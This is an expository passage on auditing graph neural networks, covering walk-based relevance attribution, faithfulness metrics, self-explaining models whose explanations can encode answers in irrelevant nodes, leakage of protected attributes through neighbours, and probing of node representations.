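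An auditor often needs the total for a group of walks rather than each score. The relevance of a subgraph $\mathcal S$ is the sum over all walks that never leave it:

$$R^{\mathcal S} = \sum_{\mathcal W \subseteq \mathcal S} R_{\mathcal W}$$

On the path, nodes a and c together score 1/4, because c cannot reach a without b. Adding b raises the score to 17/12, even though b's input is 0. With node scores, a and c would have received the full 17/12 without b.

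Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, compute this total without listing the walks. They use the distributive law, $pq + pr = p(q+r)$. Walks that share their last steps also share those factors, so the algorithm can add up the rest of each product before multiplying by the shared factors. Working backwards from the output, at each layer it sums the relevance that each node in the subgraph receives from the subgraph's nodes in the layer above, then passes the total down. This is the ordinary LRP rule with its sum restricted to the subgraph.

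A subgraph of $|\mathcal S|$ nodes and a network of $L$ layers need about $L|\mathcal S|^2$ operations instead of $|\mathcal S|^L$. For five-node subgraphs of artificial 25-node graphs, the average times were:

| Layers | Walk by walk | Shared sums |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 5 | 6.1 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| 7 | 142 seconds | 0.010 seconds |

The faster method gives the same result. But the total counts only walks that stay inside the subgraph, so distant sources can be missed. Node c alone scores 0, because its walk to a has to leave the subgraph. Xiong and colleagues therefore also define a version that counts every walk visiting the subgraph, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each position outside it. Node c then scores $\alpha^2$. Walks from a source five hops away are multiplied by at most $\alpha^5$, which is 1/32 for $\alpha = 0.5$, so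 an auditor looking for long-range dependencies should set $\alpha$ to 1. The score then equals the prediction minus the total of all walks that avoid the subgraph.

### Finding the strongest walks

Subgraph totals help only if the auditor already suspects a particular route. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Xiong and colleagues search for the $K$ walks with the highest scores. They use the max-product algorithm, which relies on a similar rule: if $p$ is not negative, the larger of $pq$ and $pr$ is $p$ times the larger of $q$ and $r$.

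Suppose first that each node has one neuron and all the fractions are positive. The search works backwards from the output. At each layer, it compares the possible next steps from every node and keeps only the strongest continuation to the output. It can discard the others because a weaker continuation remains weaker whatever came before it. With ten neighbours and six layers, this takes about 60 comparisons per node instead of checking a million walks per output.

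On the path, the search returns c → b → a. To find the second-best walk, the algorithm groups the remaining walks by the layer at which they first differ from the best one, finds the best walk in each group and picks the best of those. This gives a → a → a, with a score of 1/4. The procedure can continue until the auditor has enough walks.

The rule fails for negative fractions because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. The exact version of the algorithm therefore ranks walks by absolute value and continues until it has found $K$ positive ones. An auditor investigating a refused loan should keep the negative walks too, since they may show what lowered the score.

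Having many neurons per node creates a harder problem. The exact version finds the strongest walk from neuron to neuron, but the nodes on that walk may not form the strongest route. One route may contain a single neuron walk with a score of 0.5, while another contains 100 walks with a score of 0.01 each, for a total of 1. To rank routes between nodes, the algorithm would have to sum over neurons before taking the maximum, and it cannot swap those two operations.

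The approximate version, AMP-ave, sums over the neurons at each step and chooses the next node from the totals. This works well if relevance leaving different neurons of a node spreads in similar proportions. On four datasets, the average cosine similarity between these proportions and their mean was above 0.8. Xiong and colleagues compared AMP-ave with exhaustive searches on ten examples from each dataset and found that it generally identified the right walks, but they have no proof that it will do so on other models.

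The researchers also tested the method on simulated epidemics in networks of 1,000 people. A four-layer GNN predicted who would be infected after four steps with 82.5% accuracy, close to the 83.1% achievable with full knowledge of the simulation. The five strongest walks included the actual chain of infection 94% of the time. Chains assembled from the highest-scoring links did clearly worse. Finding the strongest walk took 0.14 seconds and finding 1,000 took 86 seconds. Scoring every walk would have taken an estimated 3,000 years or more.

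This is good evidence that AMP-ave can recover routes up to four hops long, since so many matches are unlikely to be accidental. But the recorded chain describes how the simulated disease spread, and the GNN could have reached a correct prediction another way.

### How the propagation rule changes the scores

The conservation rule fixes the total but not how the method divides it. Many versions of LRP give extra importance to positive weights by replacing each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma \max(0, w)$ when they calculate the fractions. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from a nearby node through a positive weight and −2 from a distant node through a negative one, so its value is 1:

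| $\gamma$ | Nearby node | Distant node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

With $\gamma = 3$, the distant node appears to have hardly mattered, although removing it would have tripled the neuron's value. Schnake and colleagues used this setting for their sentences, and $\gamma$ fell from 3 to 0 across the layers in the epidemic experiment. They prefer positive values because explanations with $\gamma = 0$, which amount to repeated Input×Gradient, become noisy in deep networks.

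The theory behind LRP doesn't determine the right value of $\gamma$. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives relevance by approximating the network around a reference input, and describes the choice of that reference as a free variable. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) proves that if the references may depend on each layer's input, they can be chosen to produce any explanation. Using a fixed $\gamma$ removes this freedom, but someone still has to choose its value.

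Setting $\gamma$ to 0 preserves negative evidence best, but AMP-ave's accuracy is low there and good only from about 0.2 upwards. As a reasonable precaution, auditors can repeat the analysis with several values of $\gamma$ and report only the routes that persist.

### Walks that cancel or matter only together

If a source contributes 5 along one route and −5 along another, its node score is 0, and so is the effect of setting its input to 0. The walks show both contributions, and removing either route would change the output. *Peering inside the black box* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a simulation model of water, walks among three molecules mostly raised the energy if they paused at a molecule and lowered it if they didn't.

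Esders and colleagues, who study force fields, rank walks by their absolute scores so that opposite contributions don't cancel. But two walks with scores of 5 and −5 then look important even if they always occur together and their effects cancel. Bonneau and colleagues consider a single walk too abstract to have a physical meaning, so they add up the scores of all the walks that visit the same particles. An auditor should look at both the signed total and the absolute scores.

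Long lists of walks can also hide a source whose contribution is spread across many walks. In a 20-layer model on a line, information from five hops away can take 15,504 walks without turning back, because it can stay in place at any 15 of the 20 steps. Each walk may have a tiny score even if the source determined the prediction. A source exactly 20 hops away has only one walk, so a list of the top 25 may include it and omit a more important source at five hops. A similar problem arises when a model averages over thousands of distant nodes.

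The subgraph algorithm's backward pass gives a separate total for each starting node, summing the contributions of every walk from that node that stays inside the subgraph. If the auditor uses the nodes along a suspected route as the subgraph, one pass gives the source's full contribution along that route, no matter how many layers the information stayed at a node on the way.

### Attention over all nodes

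When every node attends to every other, a walk is much less informative. Any source can reach the target in one step, so the walk may go straight to the target and stay there for the remaining layers. With 1,000 nodes and four layers, $10^{12}$ walks end at each node. The search algorithms can still handle this, because their computation grows with the square of the number of nodes, but they need a suitable propagation rule.

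*XAI for Transformers* (2022) adapts LRP to transformers and tests it on Graphormer, a graph transformer. An LRP rule that treats attention weights as fixed misses the dependency in the earlier case, where a distant node's message is 0 but the node draws attention weight away from other nodes. The rule gives every walk from that node a score of 0.

Other, more recent methods trace information through attention models. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Each entry of the product sums over all routes between two nodes, so it doesn't show the individual routes. The method also ignores the content of the messages. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) treats the layers as a flow network and computes the maximum flow between the output and the inputs. It gives each input a score rather than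 identifying a route.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to scoring walks. It uses LRP to measure how much relevance passes between pairs of internal vectors in a language model, and processes several target vectors in each backward pass to save time. A graph transformer has the same kind of internal vectors, so the technique should carry over. However, it scores each pair separately, so chaining the strongest pairs can produce a route that no single source's information followed.

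## Whether an explanation describes what the model does

A list of nodes, links or walks helps an auditor only if the model relied on them. An explanation is faithful if it names what the model used, and plausible if it names what a knowledgeable person would expect. If a credit model refuses a loan because of a stranger's missed payments, an explanation that cites the applicant's own debts is plausible but unfaithful. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* says that distinguishing faithful explanations from merely plausible ones is an unsolved evaluation problem.

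Tests against known answers mostly measure plausibility. When Proszewska and colleagues checked whether explainers ranked the relevant atoms first, they assumed that an accurate model must use those atoms. That assumption is reasonable if nothing else in the molecule predicts the label. Otherwise, the model may have used a correlated feature, and the explainer may have been right to highlight it.

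### Sufficiency and necessity

To test faithfulness without a known answer, researchers change the graph and watch the prediction. Let $R$ be the part of the graph $G$ that the explanation names, and call everything else the complement. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, define two properties:

- $R$ is strictly sufficient if no change to the complement changes the model's output.
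- $R$ is strictly necessary if every change to $R$ changes the output.

The earlier grid model outputs the larger of two readings. When both are 1, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged. If an explanation names only one reading, that reading is therefore sufficient when the other is deleted, but it is not necessary. It is not sufficient in the strict sense, because raising the other reading to 2 changes the output.

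Nobody can try every change, so each metric tries a few kinds and averages their effects:

$$S(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big], \qquad N(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big]$$

Here $f(G)$ is the model's output and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. The distribution $p_R$ covers graphs that keep the explanation and alter the complement, while $p_C$ covers graphs that do the reverse. A faithful explanation should have a small $S$ and a large $N$. The main metrics differ in the changes they make:

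| Metric | Property | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Sufficiency | Delete the whole complement |
| RFid− (robust) | Sufficiency | Delete random links from the complement |
| Suf | Sufficiency | Replace the complement with another graph's |
| Fid+ | Necessity | Delete the whole explanation |
| RFid+ (robust) | Necessity | Delete random links from the explanation |
| Nec | Necessity | Delete a set number of links from the explanation |

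Deletion can produce graphs unlike any in the training data. If an explanation consists of a nitro group, Fid− keeps only its three atoms and removes the rest of the molecule. The prediction may then change because the fragment is unfamiliar, even if the model had used only the nitro group. Removing a few random links keeps the graph closer to the original, but a molecule with missing bonds is still unusual. Suf attaches the explanation to part of another graph so that it isn't isolated, but this can produce impossible combinations.

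### What the scores can and cannot compare

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, changing the perturbations can move a faithfulness score across its entire range. The score therefore means little without a description of the perturbations used. A lender that certifies its own explanations could otherwise pick the perturbations that give the best score.

Their experiment on this point is less decisive than the proof. On Motif2, a synthetic dataset, they scored the sufficiency of explanations from three models out of 100. When they swapped complements and also deleted links, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When they only deleted links, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. The order of the two models reversed, but the gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs.

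Some necessity metrics also fail to penalise irrelevant material in an explanation. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues consider a one-layer GNN on a line of nodes, where the prediction at the first node can depend only on that node and its neighbour. One explanation contains just these two nodes, and another contains the entire line. Fid+ deletes every link in the explanation, which cuts the first node off from its neighbour in both cases, so both explanations get the same score. RFid+ has a similar flaw because it deletes the one relevant link with the same probability regardless of how many other links the explanation contains. An explanation could therefore include nodes much too far away to affect the prediction without lowering its score.

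Nec corrects this by deleting the same number of links regardless of the explanation's size. If it deletes one link, it always removes the relevant link from a one-link explanation but removes it from a ten-link explanation only 10% of the time. On Motif2, enlarging GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of links to the top 90% lowered the Nec score from 54 to 34, while RFid+ rose from 18 to 21.

Perfect faithfulness isn't a useful goal for ordinary GNNs either. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues study injective networks, which give different vectors to nodes with different surroundings. They prove that if such a network has $L$ local layers, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is the node's entire $L$-hop neighbourhood. For a graph-level prediction, it is the whole graph. These explanations don't depend on the learned weights, so an auditor learns nothing from them beyond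 the model's reach. Strict faithfulness counts even the tiniest change in output, so an auditor who ignores small changes can still get a smaller, informative explanation.

### How a self-explaining model can point to irrelevant nodes

A self-explaining GNN tries to guarantee faithfulness through its design. An extractor $e$ reads the graph, gives every node or link a score between 0 and 1, and selects a subgraph. A classifier $g$ then predicts from that subgraph:

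$$R = e(G), \qquad f(G) = g(R)$$

Although the classifier receives only $R$, $R$ may not contain everything the model relied on, because the extractor has read the whole graph and its choice of $R$ can itself carry information. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found limitations in several of these models and in the metrics for testing them. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in the peer-reviewed paper *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, show that $R$ can completely fail to reflect what the model relied on.

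Their main example is a dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes with random links between them, and the model must decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, with no links to anything. The green and violet nodes are the same in every graph, so they contain no information about the answer. Yet the following model is always right:

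$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue} \\ \text{violet} & \text{if blue} > \text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R = \text{green} \\ 1 & \text{if } R = \text{violet} \end{cases}$$

The extractor counts the red and blue nodes and uses green or violet as a code for the answer, which the classifier only decodes. A user who sees the violet node highlighted would conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive, although the model relied on the red and blue ones. Swapping green and violet in both rules gives an equally accurate model with the opposite explanations.

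The theorem generalises this example. Suppose every graph contains a particular node $z_y$ for each possible class $y$, and let $\phi(G)$ be the correct class for graph $G$. An extractor that selects $z_{\phi(G)}$ and a classifier that maps $z_y$ to $y$ together achieve the lowest possible expected loss, including the penalties used in training. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove this for five designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN), assuming that the extractor gives each node either the highest or the lowest possible score and always selects at least one node.

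The proof for SMGNN shows why a size penalty doesn't help. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\big(\lambda_1\, p_u + \lambda_2\, H(p_u)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes, $p_u$ is the score of node $u$, and the entropy $H$ is 0 when a score is exactly 0 or 1. The code always gives the correct class, so the classification loss is 0. Only one node has a score of 1, so the size penalty is $\lambda_1/n$, the smallest value possible for an explanation that isn't empty. An honest explanation that named several red and blue nodes would have a higher loss.

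A second theorem extends this to codes made of subgraphs, which need not appear in every graph. For all five designs, such a code does at least as well as the true explanation if its subgraphs are no larger than that explanation. This is especially concerning for long-range dependencies, because an explanation that includes evidence from several distant parts of the graph is likely to be larger than a one-node code.

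An extractor with only local layers still cannot base a node's score on information from beyond the extractor's reach. The green and violet nodes have no links, so such an extractor could not base their scores on the red and blue counts. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues used layers in which every node also receives a sum over the whole graph.

### How these explanations arise in ordinary training

The theorem proves that misleading solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained models on RBGV and three other datasets, using the models' usual objectives and no instruction about which nodes to select. MNISTsp contains images of handwritten digits cut into regions, MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and SST2P contains sentences labelled as positive or negative. The researchers made sure every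 SST2P sentence had exactly one comma and one full stop, which carry no information about its label.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | What the inspected explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes in negative graphs |
| RBGV | GSAT | 100% | Roughly one red or one blue node |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background regions |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit and some background |
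| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and common function words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | Words with emotional content |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | The whole sentence |

SMGNN's explanations on MNISTsp highlighted the background. They are plainly unfaithful, because the model cannot have recognised digits from the background alone. The problem with GSAT's explanations on RBGV is harder to notice, because the single blue node they highlighted looks relevant, but the model has to count all the red and blue nodes to classify every graph correctly. On MUTAG, GSAT and SMGNN highlighted individual common atoms rather than chemically meaningful groups.

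These results depend partly on the settings. The researchers tuned the models towards small explanations and cut the share of nodes DIR could select on SST2P from 60% to 10%. The same design also behaved well on one dataset and badly on another, so an auditor can't trust or reject a design in general.

Someone who controls the training can also plant such explanations, for example to hide a model's use of a protected attribute such as ethnicity.

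### Testing the metrics on known-unfaithful explanations

To find out whether faithfulness metrics would catch the problem, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues applied them to explanations that they knew to be unfaithful. The rejection ratio is the share of explanations that a metric flags. For a sufficiency metric, it is

$$\text{RejRatio} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R) \in D}\ \max_{G'}\ \mathbb{1}\{f(G') \neq f(G)\}$$

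where $D$ is the set of graphs with their explanations, $f$ now stands for the predicted class, and $G'$ runs over the altered graphs. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the class changes and 0 otherwise, so one change of class is enough for a rejection. A necessity metric instead rejects an explanation if altering it leaves the class unchanged. The researchers allowed up to 50 alterations per graph and also counted a prediction as changed if it became highly uncertain.

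They compared the existing metrics with their own, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

EST covers every graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original graph, but in practice it samples from them. It keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, does the same for the remaining links, and runs the whole model again, including the extractor. It then reports the largest change instead of the average, because averaging over many harmless deletions could obscure one that matters.

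The table gives the percentage of known-unfaithful explanations that each metric rejected, as a range over GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. Higher is better:

| Metric | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| RFid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| RFid+ | no links to delete | 61–75 | 61–65 | no links to delete |
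| Nec | no links to delete | 44–55 | 53–57 | no links to delete |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

On MUTAG, Fid+ rejected only 4–5% of the unfaithful explanations, while EST rejected 94–97%. Fid+ fails because the classifier depends on the selected atoms, which serve as its code for the answer. Deleting them changes the prediction, so the explanation appears necessary. Any necessity metric has this weakness because it cannot distinguish the code from the evidence the extractor used to choose it.

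Suf rejected slightly more explanations than EST on MUTAG, but it also rejects good ones. In a separate check on RBGV and MNISTsp, Suf rejected 35–93% of explanations that contained all the information needed for the answer, while EST rejected 1–7%. Suf's high rejection rate on MUTAG may therefore partly reflect a tendency to reject explanations regardless of their quality.

On RBGV and SST2P, EST detected only about half of the unfaithful explanations, largely because 50 random samples often miss the deletions that would change the prediction. If a graph has 41 red nodes and 39 blue ones, and each survives with a probability of one half, blue nodes outnumber red ones in about 37% of the samples, so EST soon finds a change. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, this happens only once or twice in a million samples. For GSAT on RBGV, using more samples raised EST's rejection ratio to about 65%, while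 the other metrics levelled off at around 17% or did not improve. The researchers do not report the same test for SST2P, but limited sampling is a likely cause there too.

EST gave useful warnings about the normally trained models. On MNISTsp, it rejected over 99% of SMGNN's explanations, which highlighted the background, but only 2% of GSAT's, which highlighted the digit. On SST2P, it rejected none of GSAT's explanations because they covered the whole sentence, leaving nothing outside them to delete. EST cannot detect irrelevant material in an explanation, so an auditor should also check the explanation's size.

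Passing EST does not rule out every hidden dependency either. In the grid example, an explanation that names only one reading passes because deleting the other never changes the output. EST only deletes parts of the graph, so it does not test the effect of raising the second reading to 2. It can also reject a faithful explanation because a deletion created a graph unlike those the model was trained on. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept these false alarms in order to miss fewer unfaithful explanations.

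### Protected attributes in neighbours' records

Removing a protected attribute from a person's record doesn't stop a GNN from using it, because people often have links to others in the same group, so their neighbours may reveal it. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and each of a person's contacts independently has an 80% chance of being in that person's group. If five contacts' records still state their group, the majority matches the person's group 94% of the time. A single layer that averages the neighbours' features can collect this information.

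Deleting the attribute from every record may not be enough, because other features and the pattern of links can still reveal it. *FairGU* (2026), which studies how to remove data from social-network models fairly, trains a GCN to estimate missing sensitive attributes from people's features and links. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) describes how information about a sensitive attribute becomes mixed with information that the task legitimately needs. These papers suggest that such a leak is possible, but a particular credit model has to be tested to find out whether it uses the leaked information.

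If the model no longer receives the applicant's own attribute, changing it will have no effect, so an auditor should instead hold the applicant's record fixed and change the attribute in the records of other people, including everyone whose record can affect the applicant's result. The auditor should change these records together as well as one at a time. In a model that averages the records of five contacts, changing one moves the average by only a fifth of the difference between the old and new values, which may be too little to alter a decision.

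If the attribute is missing from all the records, the auditor can change features that stand in for it, such as postcodes, or replace the applicant's contacts with those of a similar applicant from another group. They can also compare approval rates between groups, using attribute data kept outside the model, but they can't tell what caused a gap from the rates alone. Checking one attribute isn't enough. *Taipan* (2026) reports a model trained on a social network that was strongly biased on one sensitive attribute but much less biased on others.

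An experiment by Azzolin, Teso and colleagues shows why it helps to replace suspicious features as well as delete parts of the graph. They coloured two corner regions of each digit image to match its label, as a stand-in for a protected attribute. The models' explanations highlighted the digit and its immediate surroundings but not the corners. When the researchers swapped the corner colours for those of other digits, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. EST rejected only 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 54% of GSAT's, while RFid− rejected 0% and 16%. The swap is a much clearer test, but the auditor has to know which attribute to suspect.

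A self-explaining model's explanation could omit a neighbour's attribute in the same way. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues describe a version of RBGV in which the task is to predict whether each node has more red or blue neighbours. The extractor can again select a green or violet node as its code, and the explanation would then omit the neighbours whose colours determined the answer.

### Whether better training can repair self-explaining models

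Some self-explaining models may still be faithful despite these failures, and researchers have proposed repairs to both the design and the training. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) tried to stop information from leaking from the complement into the classifier. They gave irrelevant links scores of exactly 0, made the final readout count only the explanation, gave the classifier the original features instead of already mixed vectors, and removed operations that combine distant nodes.

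Restricting the readout improved faithfulness in 10 of the 15 cases where a small explanation made sense. Using exact zeros helped a model called RAGE but reduced GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53%. Even with these changes, the extractor can still use the complement when it chooses the explanation, so they can't prevent the green-and-violet code.

The strength of the size penalty also matters. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that a weak penalty leaves redundant material in explanations, which then differ between models trained from different random starts. They recommend combining several models' explanations. But too strong a penalty can make predictions less accurate. In the preprint *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that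 SMGNN's accuracy on a synthetic dataset fell from 95–97% to 81% as they strengthened the penalty.

A more direct repair uses self-consistency. If an explanation contains the evidence that the model needs, running the model on the explanation alone should produce the same explanation again. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, fine-tune models to meet this condition and report better explanations on several measures without a change of architecture. The preprint offers a cheaper correction that needs no training. It runs the model twice and lowers a link's score $m$ according to how much it changed:

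$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the scores from the two runs, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. The extra run adds about 4–6% to the computation. In the preprint's synthetic tests, most of the links whose scores changed were outside the patterns that determined the label, so the correction can remove noise.

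However, self-consistency cannot rule out a hidden code. In the RBGV example, running the extractor on the green node alone selects green again, because zero red nodes and zero blue nodes count as a tie. The violet node alone would also produce green, unless the extractor has an extra rule to select violet whenever it is the only node present. With that rule, all the extractor's explanations are self-consistent but just as misleading as before. Its accuracy stays perfect because no real graph consists of only a violet node.

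Other fixes have similar gaps. One trains a second predictor on the complement and trains the extractor to leave nothing useful there. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues point out that DIR uses a similar mechanism and still highlighted punctuation. Another has the extractor and classifier share an encoder, but GSAT does this and still gave a single node as its explanation on RBGV.

A better search for deletions that change the model's answer would address EST's main weakness more directly. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues suggest looking for better ways to sample the altered graphs. An auditor with access to the model could use gradients to choose which nodes to delete, instead of picking them at random. In the graph with 60 red and 20 blue nodes, deleting 41 red nodes would be enough to change the answer and show that the green explanation doesn't describe what the model does.

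## What node representations encode

If changing a distant input has no effect on a prediction, the information may never have reached the target node, or it may have arrived and had no effect on the later layers. In the Marked PathCopy task, GatedGCN's prediction never changed when Bianchi altered a source label 15 hops away, which is consistent with both explanations. An auditor has to examine the node vectors to tell them apart.

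### Probes

A probe is a simple model that predicts some property from a network's internal vectors. The auditor freezes the network, runs it on many graphs, and records each internal vector $z_i$ together with the true value $p_i$ of the property. The auditor then trains the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. The most common kind is a linear probe, which predicts $\hat p_i = w \cdot z_i + b$ with learned $w$ and $b$. *Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) counts a property as encoded if a probe can reliably extract it.

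A model can encode a property without using it. Suppose one entry of an applicant's vector holds the average number of missed payments among their contacts, but the final layer multiplies that entry by 0. A probe can recover the average perfectly, even though the average has no effect on the loan decision. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn against assuming that a model uses every property it encodes, and cite language models that encoded linguistic properties their task did not require.

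A linear probe can also miss information that a node's vector contains. Suppose a node's own value $s$ and a remote value $r$ are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the node's vector stores $s$ and the product $sr$. Multiplying the two entries gives $r$ exactly, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, and a linear regression explains none of the variation in $r$.

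A more flexible probe would find $r$, but it could also learn accidental patterns in its training data. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether probes should be as simple or as powerful as possible. The choice should depend on the claim. A linear probe suits the claim that later layers could easily use the information. An auditor who thinks a forbidden dependency is absent should also try a stronger probe, though failing to find the information even then doesn't prove that it is absent.

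### Probing for a distant node

To test whether a node's representation encodes information from distant nodes, the auditor picks pairs of nodes $u$ and $v$ that are $d$ hops apart and trains a separate probe for each layer $\ell$ to predict $u$'s feature $x_u$ from $v$'s representation $h_v^{(\ell)}$. Probes can also be trained to predict the length of the path to a marked node, or a property of the whole graph such as its number of cycles.

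In a local model, $h_v^{(\ell)}$ cannot depend on $x_u$ before layer $d$, where $d$ is the number of hops between $u$ and $v$. If a probe uses the layer 2 vector to predict the income of a stranger five hops away, it must be relying on a correlation, such as people in the same neighbourhood having similar incomes. The early layers therefore give a baseline, and only an improvement from layer $d$ onwards can come from the remote node itself. A probe that receives only the original features of nearby nodes also gives a baseline, and it works for models with global attention too, where information can arrive in the first layer.

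Another control is an untrained network with random weights. On the earlier path a–b–c–d–e, suppose node a stores its values after one and two rounds of averaging:

$$x_1 = \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{5}{12}a + \tfrac{5}{12}b + \tfrac16 c$$

A linear probe can recover c perfectly, because $c = 6x_2 - 5x_1$. This network has learned nothing, so the result shows only that averaging preserves c when the node keeps both $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the node kept only $x_2$ and the inputs were independent and equally variable, the best linear probe would explain 7% of the variation in c.

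*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026), a study of language models, adds a control with shuffled labels. If the probe succeeds on these, something is wrong with the test. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* compares a trained network and a random one with a third network, trained together with the model that reads its vectors. A GNN trained this way would give an idea of how much distant information the architecture can carry when training rewards it.

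Akhondzadeh and colleagues also introduced pairwise probing, which compares vectors before and after a change to the input. They removed a chemical group from each molecule and found that, for nitro groups, the vectors moved in similar directions. An auditor could use the same method to change one feature of a distant node and keep everything else fixed. Any change in the target node's vector must then come from that feature, so correlations between nodes can't explain it.

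### The probing studies since 2023

Akhondzadeh and colleagues probed two message-passing models and four graph transformers, all trained to predict an electronic property of molecules. They tested whether the models' representations encode ten ring structures and chemical groups, as well as measures of three-dimensional shape, although the models received only atoms and bonds as input. The score for a ring or group is the chance that the probe ranks a molecule that has it above one that doesn't. The score for shape is $R^2$, the share of variation the probe explains, which is negative if the probe does worse than always predicting the mean.

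| Model | Groups, untrained | Groups, trained | Shape, untrained | Shape, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.905 | 0.925 | no result | no result |
| GIN | 0.897 | 0.799 | −0.55 | −139 |
| Graphormer | 0.975 | 0.965 | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| GRPE | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GraphGPS | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| TokenGT | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Probes predicted chemical groups better from four of the six untrained networks than from their trained versions. Without this comparison, the transformers' high scores would look like evidence of learned chemistry. Training did help three of the transformers encode shape. But a probe that saw only the sum of the atoms' input features explained 83% of the variation in the radius of gyration, a measure of shape, probably because the sum grows with the size of the molecule. A property of the whole graph can therefore be easy to predict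 without any communication between distant atoms.

The probes found the most information about chemical groups after the first layer and less in later layers. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged alongside its output, slowed this decline. These groups are mostly compact, so the decline does not show what happens to information from distant atoms.

Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, probed for properties of the graph itself. In their Grid-House dataset, each graph contains a grid, a house-shaped pattern, or both, attached to a random tree-like graph. The model must recognise the graphs with both, which are the only ones with five squares, because a grid has four and a house has one. Of the properties tested, the number of squares was the easiest to read from the vectors.

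They take this as evidence that the models solve the task by counting squares. However, a probe given only the correct answer can predict the number of squares fairly well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.58 if half the graphs contain both patterns and the rest are split evenly between grids and houses. Any accurate model would reach that score, however it worked. One model, a GIN, apparently stored more than the answer, because one of its layers also separated the grid-only graphs from the house-only ones.

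Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues also found information about global properties in early layers, which they could not explain. Their probe probably found this information because, before the pooling step, it received the vectors of all the nodes, sorted by length and padded with zeros. The probe could combine information from distant nodes itself, and the padding revealed the size of the graph. A probe can test what has reached one node only if it receives that node's vector alone.

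On ClinTox, a dataset of drug molecules labelled by toxicity, the $R^2$ for the spectral radius (a measure of how densely the atoms are connected) fell from 0.74 just after pooling to 0.07 in the last layer. This drop makes the suggestion by Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues that the model uses this property to predict toxicity less convincing, although the model could have used it nonlinearly.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning*, tested whether pairs of node vectors encode path length. Their probe learns a matrix $B$ such that

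$$\big\| B(h_i - h_j) \big\|^2 \approx d(i,j)$$

The probe used only pairs of nodes up to three hops apart, to save computation. The control was a neural network that ignores links. On the citation network Cora, GCN and the control both scored 11.24 (higher is better), so GCN's vectors gave the probe no measurable advantage. On Yelp, a network of users and the businesses they reviewed, GCN scored 32.02 and the control 14.04.

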